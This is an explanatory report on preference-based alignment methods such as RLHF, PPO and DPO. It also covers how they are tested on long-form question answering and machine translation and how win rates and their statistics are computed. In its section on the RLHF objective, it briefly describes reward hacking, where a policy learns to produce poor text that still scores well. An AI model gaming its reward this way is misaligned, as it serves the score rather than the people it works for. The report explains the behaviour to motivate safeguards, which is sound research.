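# Testing preference-based alignment methods on long-form question answering and machine translation

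## Preference training, the RLHF baseline and the two kinds of test

Preference training adjusts a language model towards outputs that people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Researchers often propose new methods, and they usually support them by comparing a model trained with the new method to one trained with an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both models respond to the same prompts, and a judge picks the better output. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the researchers trained the RLHF model and what kind of output they asked both models for.

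### From example answers to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work treats as standard. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, on about 13,000 training prompts to produce the supervised model. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same prompt with a label showing which is better.

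A reward model learns from these pairs. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, and training pushes that number up for outputs that people preferred. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one output depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. The loss that training minimises is

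$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ is the other output, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. If both outputs get the same score, the predicted probability of preferring $y_w$ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

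Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a better model alone could not have raised those figures by much.

### The RLHF objective, PPO and GRPO

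With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy: a rule, written $\pi_\theta$, that assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

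The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the supervised model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

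The penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised model, because the reward model was trained on outputs similar to that model's and its scores are less reliable for text that differs from them. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce poor text that scores well, which is called reward hacking. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that optimising the reward without a penalty makes a model's text less coherent.

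Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this objective. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a value network estimates what score to expect at each point in the text. PPO raises the probability of the words that led to a better result than estimated and lowers it when the result falls short. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by changing those probabilities. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once (policy, reference model, reward model and value network) and describe PPO as hard for non-specialists to tune. GRPO, a more recent algorithm, does without the value network. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) describes GRPO as normalising rewards within a group, which means that the policy writes several outputs for one prompt and the algorithm measures each reward against the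 others.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. For any reward $r$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

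In words, take the reference model and multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one, and it is very expensive to estimate because it is a sum over every possible output. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of the ideal one leaves the DPO loss:

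$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-ratio in place of the score. Each training step makes the preferred output more likely and the other less likely, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy does not need to generate text during training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens the procedure to supervised learning, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment. Variants soon followed. Translation researchers adopted one of them, contrastive preference optimization, which drops the reference model.

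DPO and PPO can behave differently in practice, even though both start from the same RLHF objective. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example that has three possible outputs. The reference model never produces the third, and the only preference pair in the data ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second output has zero probability, so a policy that produces the first output 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the loss. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective rules that policy out.

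*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model makes the worse output 20 times as likely as the better one, the better output's true reward is higher by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal RLHF policy then multiplies the odds of the better output by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, so the worse output is still more likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. By their own account, the RLHF optimum also favours the worse output in such a case, so the example is at least as much a warning about weak reference models as an argument against DPO.

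### What "beating the RLHF baseline" means

An RLHF baseline is a model trained by reinforcement learning against one overall reward learned from human preferences. A new model beats the baseline if a judge prefers its outputs in more than half of the comparisons, and the share it wins is its win rate. For a fair test of the method, both models should start from the same supervised model and learn from the same material, and the researchers should tune each with similar effort. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) come close to this design in *ALaRM*. They trained a small model, T5-large, by PPO on a single overall reward, and trained the same starting model on that reward combined with a second one for factual accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compared the two models' outputs.

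Many comparisons are looser, and the original DPO paper contains both a good baseline and a bad one. For summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO and PPO from the same supervised model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, 272 respondents preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. For dialogue, however, the team used a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no fine-tuning. They reported this and, as a stand-in for PPO, used the best of 128 outputs from the supervised model, as ranked by a learned reward. The dialogue result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO compares with a working PPO model.

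Xu and colleagues later reran the dialogue comparison with a carefully tuned PPO model. On the same Anthropic dialogue data, with Llama 2 7B as the base model and GPT-4 as judge, PPO beat DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties. They credit three adjustments: rescaling the advantage estimates (how far each result beats expectation), using much larger training batches, and updating the reference model slowly during training. The adjustments had the greatest effect on programming problems. On the introductory problems of the APPS benchmark, the supervised model that PPO started from solved 38.6%, PPO without the adjustments solved 18.0%, and PPO with all three solved 44.4%.

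Beating a weak baseline is poor evidence for a method because almost any method can do it. Ahmadian and colleagues, who were arguing for a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm called RLOO, also trained a 7B Llama model on the Anthropic dialogue data. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with the preferred answers in the dataset. PPO won 32.0% of the time, DPO 61.9% and RLOO 64.1%. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 104.4 for DPO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong in some basic way. RLOO led PPO by 32 points but DPO by only about two, so a reader who saw only the comparison with PPO would think far better of RLOO than the comparison with DPO warrants.

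DPO can also be a weak baseline. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of several sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, with another Qwen model as judge, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), which means the best would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO's gain over the supervised model was 176 points, a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings fell below the supervised model. A new method can therefore appear much better than DPO only because DPO was trained with a poor learning rate.

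One method's lead over another tends to shrink when a single researcher changes only the loss. Li trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each on the same data and code. None did significantly better than plain DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The study is a single-author preprint, and its evidence comes from a short-answer test. The fixed learning rate may also have suited some versions better than others, which is a real concern given what Mahadik and colleagues found.

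### Short answers and long outputs

GSM8K is a short-answer benchmark with 1,319 test problems, each with one correct number. A program marks each answer against a key, so nobody has to judge quality and anyone can repeat the marking. The score still depends on how the program finds the answer. One 3-billion-parameter model in Li's study scored 62.9% when the program searched the response flexibly for the final number and 10.69% when it required the prescribed format, so most of the answers marked wrong under the stricter rule had the right number in the wrong format.

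A long-form question can have many acceptable answers. Explanations of why the sky is blue, for example, can differ in order, detail and tone. An explanation may also be right in its first paragraph and wrong in its second, so a single mark of "correct" or "incorrect" does not show which parts are wrong. Lai and colleagues reused three reward models that assess different qualities separately. One checks parts of sentences for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, another checks each sentence for wrong or unverified facts, and the third assesses the completeness of the whole answer. A judge who must pick one winner has to weigh all of these qualities, and two careful judges may weigh them differently.

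Short tests also cover only part of what people want from a language model. In the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, classification and question answering made up about 18%, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Those figures are from 2022, and usage has surely changed since. The team also compared the RLHF model directly with a GPT-3 model they had fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of public language tasks, and their contractors preferred the RLHF model's outputs 78% of the time.

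The choice of test can change which model becomes the baseline. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues found that the learning rate that did best on fixed tests, mostly short-answer and multiple-choice, was five times the one that did best on judged chat tests. Rankings of the settings agreed fairly well across the chat tests (average rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size) but hardly at all across the fixed tests (−0.10 to 0.27). Some of that disagreement is expected because the fixed tests cover quite different skills. Mahadik and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement among chat tests could come from a bias that the judges share.

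### Why long answers and translations make a useful pair

Lai and colleagues tested their method on long-form question answering as an example of tasks so complex that people struggle to compare outputs consistently. They also tested it on machine translation, as an example of tasks in which preferences vary with the purpose. A reader of novels and a reader of technical manuals, for instance, want different things from a translation of the same sentence.

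The pair is also useful because both tasks are open-ended but differ in how easily a judge can check the output. A translation always has a source text to check it against. For the Spanish sentence "El comité no aprobó el presupuesto", "The committee did not approve the budget" is a good translation, and "The budget did not get the committee's approval" is acceptable. "The committee approved the budget" is fluent but wrong, and anyone who reads both languages can see the error without knowing anything about the committee. A long answer often has no comparable source. The question does not contain the facts, so a judge must already know them, look them up, or go by how convincing the answer sounds.

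The contrast between the two tasks depends on how researchers build the question-answering task. In the data that Lai and colleagues used, each question comes with passages from Wikipedia, and the factuality reward model checks sentences against them. That brings the task closer to translation, and good results on it do not establish that a method keeps a model accurate when it must answer from memory.

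## The tasks used and what one test item contains

Researchers tend to test preference methods on a few tasks, including two from the original DPO paper. In Anthropic HH, a collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, an item is a conversation that ends with a person's message, and the model writes the next reply. In TL;DR, an item is a Reddit post, which the model briefly summarizes. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used both, along with UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs for general instructions. They measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's output above the supervised model's. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two other common tests, also consist of general instructions, and a language model compares each output with one from a fixed reference system.

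Long-form question answering and translation seem to make up a smaller share of this work. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier open datasets of preference pairs, six of which cover chat. Only WebGPT Comparisons, with 20,000 pairs, covers answering questions from web sources, and none specialises in translation. The list is a selection of training sets, so it gives only a rough idea of what researchers test. Translation researchers also have their own test sets and an annual competition. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes one of this year's entries, a model that the company Cohere trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning.

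### Where long-form questions come from

Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected the ELI5 dataset, which has about 270,000 questions posted up to July 2018 on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept a question only if it and at least one answer had a score (up-votes minus down-votes) of two or more, and they used the top-scoring answer as the reference. About 45% of the questions are "why" questions and 27% are "how" questions. For 63%, at least one other answer also passed the vote threshold, so a model's answer can differ a good deal from the reference and still be good.

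Each ELI5 question comes with a support document of 858 words on average, which Fan and colleagues put together from passages on 100 web pages. They checked 500 items by hand and found the complete answer in 65% of the support documents, so a model that relies on the document alone will often lack part of the answer.

Researchers do not all use the same version of ELI5, so two results reported on it may share neither questions nor sources. *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (2022) uses a version with 1,507 development questions and Wikipedia as the source, although Fan and colleagues had found Wikipedia too narrow for the forum's topics. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses its own sample of 1,056 test questions.

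Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) built *ASQA* to give long answers a clearer standard of correctness. Its 6,316 questions are factual but ambiguous. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two right answers because a revolution that year replaced one king with another. The questions come from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset that lists each question's possible readings with a short answer to each. Stelmakh and colleagues gave 27 trained annotators these lists and relevant Wikipedia passages, and asked them to write a paragraph that covers every reading of a question and explains how the answers relate. Each development and test question has two such paragraphs as references.

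Two people who answer the same ASQA question write much more similar text than two people who answer the same ELI5 question, scoring 49.6 against 16.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words. Stelmakh and colleagues caution that both ASQA annotators worked from the same list of interpretations of the question, which may inflate the ASQA score. The original ASQA task requires a system to find its own sources. QA-Feedback, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built from ASQA for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, supplies the passages and so turns the task into reading comprehension.

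LongFact and the biography prompts have no reference answers. LongFact contains 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *Beyond Precision* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the prompts, each about a particular concept or object, and *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) says the expected response is at least several paragraphs long. *FactAlign* (2024) added a request for as many details and examples as possible, which gives a checker more to check but makes the answers denser than most people would want. It checked the answers against Wikipedia, while *Beyond Precision* uses Google Search.

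In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) prompted models with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of one of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because these contain specific claims, with little room for opinion, and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. The people vary widely in nationality, profession and fame.

| Test | Who wrote the questions | Passages supplied to the model | Typical answer length | Reference answer |
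|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Reddit users | Web passages in the original version | 131 words | Top-voted Reddit answer |
| ASQA | People asking factual questions | None, but QA-Feedback adds Wikipedia passages | 65 words | Two in the development and test sets |
| LongFact | GPT-4 | None | Several paragraphs | None |
| Biographies | Researchers, with one template and 183 names | None | 111 to 155 words | None |

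The lengths for ELI5 and ASQA are averages for human answers, and those for biographies are averages for three commercial systems from 2023. Newer models may write more or less. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any further training, made about 121 factual claims per LongFact answer and 61 per biography, so an evaluator has roughly twice as many claims to check in each LongFact answer.

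### One question with two answers

"Who directed Scarface?" is an ASQA question that *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022) uses as an example. The dataset lists two readings: Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film, and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 one. Suppose that two models give these answers:

- "Brian De Palma directed Scarface (1983). Al Pacino plays Tony Montana, a Cuban refugee who becomes a powerful drug dealer in Miami."
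- "There are two films called Scarface. Howard Hawks directed the original in 1932, and Brian De Palma directed the remake, which came out in 1985."

Everything in the De Palma answer is true, but a reader who had the older film in mind would get the wrong director. The two-film answer helps readers who had either film in mind, but it gets one date wrong. A judge has to decide whether a missing director is worse than a wrong date. A judge who doesn't know the date and has no source to check will probably prefer the two-film answer without noticing the error.

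Automatic scores also rank this pair differently. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) describes one ASQA score as the share of the listed short answers that appear in the output. The De Palma answer names one of the two directors and gets half marks, while the two-film answer gets full marks. Checking each claim separately reverses the order, because every claim in the De Palma answer is true and about one in four in the two-film answer is false. A researcher who reports only one of these scores is therefore choosing whether to penalize missing answers or false claims.

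### From single sentences to whole documents

FLORES-200 is a set of sentences, each translated into about 200 languages. Its development set has 997 items, according to *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026). Because every language has the same sentences, researchers can test translation between any two languages, including pairs with little other material. The drawback is that each sentence has only one original language, so in most directions the source text is itself a translation.

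The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects new texts every year in their original language and has people translate them. The sources for the 2025 competition include newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, automatic transcripts of YouTube clips and a story by an amateur writer (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The test set has roughly 9,000 words for each kind of text in each source language.

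WMT25 also gave participants whole documents, or the opening part of some long texts, rather than separate sentences. A single sentence may not contain everything a translator needs. For example, the German translation of "It was broken" can begin with *er*, *sie* or *es*, depending on the grammatical gender of the German noun for whatever broke, and the English noun may be two sentences back. The English news set has 14 articles with 364 sentences. The organisers divided the articles into 94 segments of about 95 words each, without splitting paragraphs, and systems could translate a whole article at once or one segment at a time.

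Longer test items may still require little use of context. *Discourse Dependency* (2026) measures how much each segment depends on the surrounding text in WMT25 and in WMT24++, an expanded version of the previous year's set. WMT25 has considerably more segments that depend heavily on context, but most segments in both sets depend on it only slightly or moderately. A system that translates each segment in isolation could therefore still do fairly well.

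### How WMT25 selected harder texts

The WMT25 organisers used difficulty sampling to choose harder source texts. A model used only the source text to predict how well systems would translate each paragraph. The organisers averaged these scores for each document and kept the documents with the lowest averages. They then read these documents and removed any that were garbled, since a text can be hard to translate just because it makes no sense. For the speech clips, they discarded 90% of the documents at the scoring stage and about two thirds of the rest by hand.

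There is some evidence that such predictions work. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) used an earlier model of the same kind to select the quarter of the WMT24 source texts predicted to be hardest. Translations of these texts received lower human ratings on average than translations of a random quarter, and fewer were perfect. The WMT25 organisers applied the method only to news, speech and social media, because the other domains had too little material. The literary texts, which were not selected this way, proved the easiest to translate, although their genre may also have contributed.

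WMT (2026) announced that each item in the 2026 test set would include an instruction, such as to use a certain level of formality or follow a glossary, and that ignoring it would count as a translation error. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the released material covers 16 language pairs and contains 3,277 documents, 2,706 of which come with video or screenshots. Human annotators judge the translations against the video or screenshot, so a system can lose marks for mistakes in the transcript it works from.

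Many of the 2026 language pairs have no human reference translation. According to WMT's page on automatic evaluation (2026), the existing references are machine translations that people have corrected or a program has selected. A metric that rewards closeness to such a reference may favour systems similar to the one that produced the original translation.

### One source sentence with two translations

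*Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects examples that strong systems translate badly. One is an error message of the kind that software displays: "The file could not be saved. Please try again." The task is to translate it into German in fewer than 20 characters. Two of the systems' outputs were:

- "Datei konnte nicht gespeichert werden." ("File could not be saved."), from GPT 5.4 Mini
- "Fehler:neuspeichern" (roughly "Error:saveagain"), from DeepSeek V4 Pro

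Without the length limit, almost any judge would prefer GPT's version, which is natural German and leaves out only the request to try again. But at 38 characters it exceeds the limit, and the end might not show on a small screen. DeepSeek's version meets the limit at 19 characters and keeps the idea of saving again, but it runs words together, lacks a space after the colon and does not mention a file. The judge has to decide whether the length limit matters more than the quality of the sentence.

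The benchmark's rule for this item covers only length, so DeepSeek's version passes. The human translation, "Nicht gespeichert." ("Not saved."), also passes, at 18 characters, and reads well. It leaves out the file and the request to try again, which a judge comparing it word for word with the source would mark as omissions. A judge needs to know what the text is for, as well as both languages, to assess translations for this item.

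### How the choice of items limits a claim

When a test supplies passages, it mainly measures whether the model sticks to them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates this faithfulness from factual accuracy. In one of its examples, a supplied document gives an absurd location for the 2024 Olympics and the model answers "Paris", which is true but unfaithful to the document. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar standard in their preference data, where a good response follows the supplied text even if that text conflicts with what the model learned in training. Measuring what the model knows requires items without passages, such as LongFact or biography prompts.

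Public test sets may also be in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues report this for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which they now consider saturated. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* notes that the developers of Bloomz, a multilingual model, trained it on FLORES. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a search of training data for items from FLORES and WMT23, with a score for how much of each source or translation was found. ELI5 is clearly vulnerable because its reference answers are public Reddit posts. Fan and colleagues kept similar questions from appearing in both their training and test sets, but this doesn't help if a model has already been trained on the Reddit posts.

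New test items are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. WMT25's news articles dated from February 2025 and its English story from April 2025, so models trained before then could not have seen them, but later models may have. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, and must then show that scores stay stable from one set of questions to the next. Leaked items do the most harm when researchers compare their model with an outside system that had different training data. Two models with the same starting point have seen the same leaked items, although memorised answers can still make their outputs look more alike.

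Easy items make it hard to tell systems apart. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere report that their model, after only its first stage of fine-tuning, translated more than 90% of their training documents without a major error. Suppose that two systems do equally well on 90 of 100 texts and one wins 8 of the other 10. If each tie counts as half a win, the better system's win rate is 53% overall but 80% on the ten hard texts. Cohere's results for 14 systems fit this pattern, since their scores span about 5 points on WMT24++ and 16 points on the WMT26 set. However, Cohere used a different automatic metric for each set, which may explain some of the difference in spread.

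The same applies to questions. When Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, Wikipedia supported about 80% of its claims about the best-known people and 16% of those about the most obscure. A test with only famous names would have made it look far more reliable than one with only obscure names. However, selecting hard items means the result no longer describes ordinary use. In the translation example, both systems would translate 90 out of 100 everyday texts equally well, so a customer with such texts might reasonably choose the cheaper one.

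## How a win rate is computed and what it can show

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins. Its value depends on how the researchers treat ties and which opponent they choose. How much it can show depends on the number of comparisons and how the researchers selected the models.

### Three rules for ties

Let $W$, $T$ and $L$ be the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and let $n$ be their total. Researchers handle ties in one of three ways:

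- Half credit counts each tie as half a win, so the win rate is $(W + T/2)/n$.
- Dropping ties leaves only the comparisons with a winner, so the win rate is $W/(W+L)$.
- Reporting ties apart gives three percentages, $W/n$, $T/n$ and $L/n$.

The Fine-Grained RLHF study by Wu, Hu and colleagues, who built the QA-Feedback questions, reports ties separately. The team trained one model on separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and trained a second as an RLHF baseline, which they call "preference RLHF". Human annotators compared the two models' long answers to 200 questions. They preferred the first model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the baseline's in 24.5%, and called a tie in 45%.

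The new model has 61 wins, 90 ties and 49 losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of $(61+45)/200$, or 53%, and dropping the ties gives $61/110$, or 55.5%. A reader who saw only the share of outright wins, $61/200$ or 30.5%, might think the new model had lost.

The rule for counting ties matters more when ties are common. The annotators also compared the answers on completeness alone, and the new model had 39 wins (19.5%), 142 ties (71%) and 19 losses (9.5%). Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 55%, while dropping ties gives 67%. The higher figure is correct, but it describes only the 58 questions on which the annotators found one answer more complete than the other.

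### Standard error and the sign test

A different set of 200 questions would have given a somewhat different win rate. The standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. With half credit, each comparison scores 1, ½ or 0, and the standard error of the average score $\hat{w}$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{W + T/4}{n} - \hat{w}^2\right)}$$

The part in brackets is the variance of the scores. For the overall comparison it is $0.4175 - 0.2809 = 0.1366$, and the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the 53% result, from roughly 48% to 58%. The interval includes 50%, so the data are consistent with both a modest advantage for the new model and no advantage.

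The sign test asks how surprising the split between wins and losses would be if the two systems were equally good. It ignores ties and treats each remaining comparison as the toss of a fair coin. For 61 wins in 110 decided comparisons, the two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=61}^{110}\binom{110}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{110} \approx 0.29$$

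Equally good systems would produce such a split about three times in ten, so the overall result is weak evidence that people prefer the new method. The evidence on completeness is much stronger, since a 39 to 19 split has a p-value of about 0.01.

Wu, Hu and colleagues also compared completeness with two supervised models. One was trained on 1,000 human-written answers and was the starting point for both RLHF models. The other, SFT-Full, was trained on the human answers to all 3,853 training questions. The table gives the counts for all four comparisons, with win rates and p-values calculated from the published percentages.

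| Quality judged and opponent | Wins, ties, losses | Win rate, half credit | Win rate, ties dropped | Sign-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, preference RLHF | 61, 90, 49 | 53.0% ± 5.1 | 55.5% | 0.29 |
| Completeness, preference RLHF | 39, 142, 19 | 55.0% ± 3.7 | 67.2% | 0.01 |
| Completeness, supervised model (1,000 answers) | 46, 131, 23 | 55.8% ± 4.0 | 66.7% | 0.01 |
| Completeness, SFT-Full | 44, 122, 34 | 52.5% ± 4.3 | 56.4% | 0.31 |

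Wu, Hu and colleagues describe their model's answers as more complete than those of SFT-Full, but a 44 to 34 split is too close to support that with any confidence. Running several tests also makes a chance result more likely. If there were no real differences and the four tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Two results near 0.01 are still hard to explain by chance.

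A small p-value does not mean a large advantage. The sign test gives the same p-value for 61 wins and 49 losses whether there are 90 ties or 9,000, although 9,000 ties would bring the half-credit win rate down to 50.1%. Readers therefore need both the p-value and the win rate.

### How many comparisons a small advantage needs

Suppose that the new model's true win rate is 53%. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level needs about

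$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, s^2}{d^2}$$

comparisons. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $d$ is the distance from 50%, and 7.85 is the square of $1.96 + 0.84$, the values that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. With $s = 0.37$, as in the overall comparison, and $d = 0.03$, the answer is roughly 1,200 comparisons. If the judge never called a tie, $s$ would be about 0.5 and the team would need nearly 2,200.

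A study with 200 comparisons has only about a one in five chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%. The true win rate must be at least about 57% for a study of this size to detect it 80% of the time. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the advantages they detect. With 200 comparisons and ties this common, a result is significant only if the observed win rate is about 55% or more, so every study that detected a true win rate of 53% would overstate it.

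These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, which is often untrue in translation. The 94 English news segments in WMT25 come from only 14 articles. A system that gets the subject of an article wrong may lose on every segment, so the 94 verdicts carry less information than verdicts on 94 unrelated texts would. One solution is to average the scores within each article and calculate the standard error from the 14 averages.

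### Differences between training runs

The standard error above estimates only how much the win rate would vary if the same two trained models answered new questions. Training also involves chance, because the order of the data is random and a policy in reinforcement learning samples the outputs it learns from. If the researchers trained both models again, the new pair might have a different win rate on the same questions.

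Wu, Hu and colleagues trained three times and drew the answers for human evaluation from all three runs. This is safer than relying on one run, which might be unusually good or bad. However, they report only one pooled result for the human comparisons, so readers cannot see whether the new method won in all three runs or did well in only one.

Adding more questions would not remove the uncertainty that comes from retraining. Suppose, for illustration, that the true win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points. With three runs, this adds about 1.7 points of uncertainty, which raises the total standard error at 200 questions from 2.6 to 3.1 points. At 1,200 questions, the part due to the choice of questions falls to 1.1 points, but the total is still 2.0. A real figure for the variation between runs would have to come from separate results for each run,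 which a design like that of Li's study of DPO versions, with five runs for each version, can provide.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A win rate compares two systems. To rank several, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model again, this time with a strength $\beta_i$ for each system $i$ in place of a reward for each output. The chance that system $i$ beats system $j$ is then $\sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$. The researchers choose the strengths that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising

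$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij} \ln \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, with half a win to each side for a tie. For two systems, this only restates the win rate $w$ on another scale, since the difference in strength is $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. A win rate of 53% corresponds to a difference of 0.12, or 21 points on the Elo scale.

With three or more systems, the model also makes predictions that can be wrong. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each difference in strength is about 0.405. The difference between A and C is then 0.81, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time. Real judges may not behave this way, so unless A and C have been compared directly, the 69% is an estimate that depends on the model.

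### How the opponent changes the result

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared one new method with several opponents. Their method, P3O, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has the policy write two outputs for each prompt. Leaving out the clipping and the correction for slightly outdated samples, each pair changes the policy in the direction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}$$

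This makes the output with the higher reward more likely relative to the other, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, which suits a reward model trained only on comparisons. With PPO, adding 10 changes the updates until the value network has learned the extra 10.

The team trained P3O, PPO and a version of DPO on the Anthropic dialogue data, using the same supervised model as the starting point and the same reward model. In this version of DPO, the policy generates new outputs during training and the reward model labels the pairs. The team tried five learning rates for PPO and used the best one for all three methods, which if anything favours PPO. GPT-4 then compared every pair of the four models, including the supervised one, with the two responses shown in random order. P3O won 57.0% of its comparisons with PPO and 69.3% of those with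 the supervised model.

The P3O model is the same in both cases, so the 12-point difference is due to the opponent. Readers cannot fairly compare either figure with a win rate from another paper that used a different opponent. The comparison with PPO is the relevant one for claiming that P3O improves on standard RLHF.

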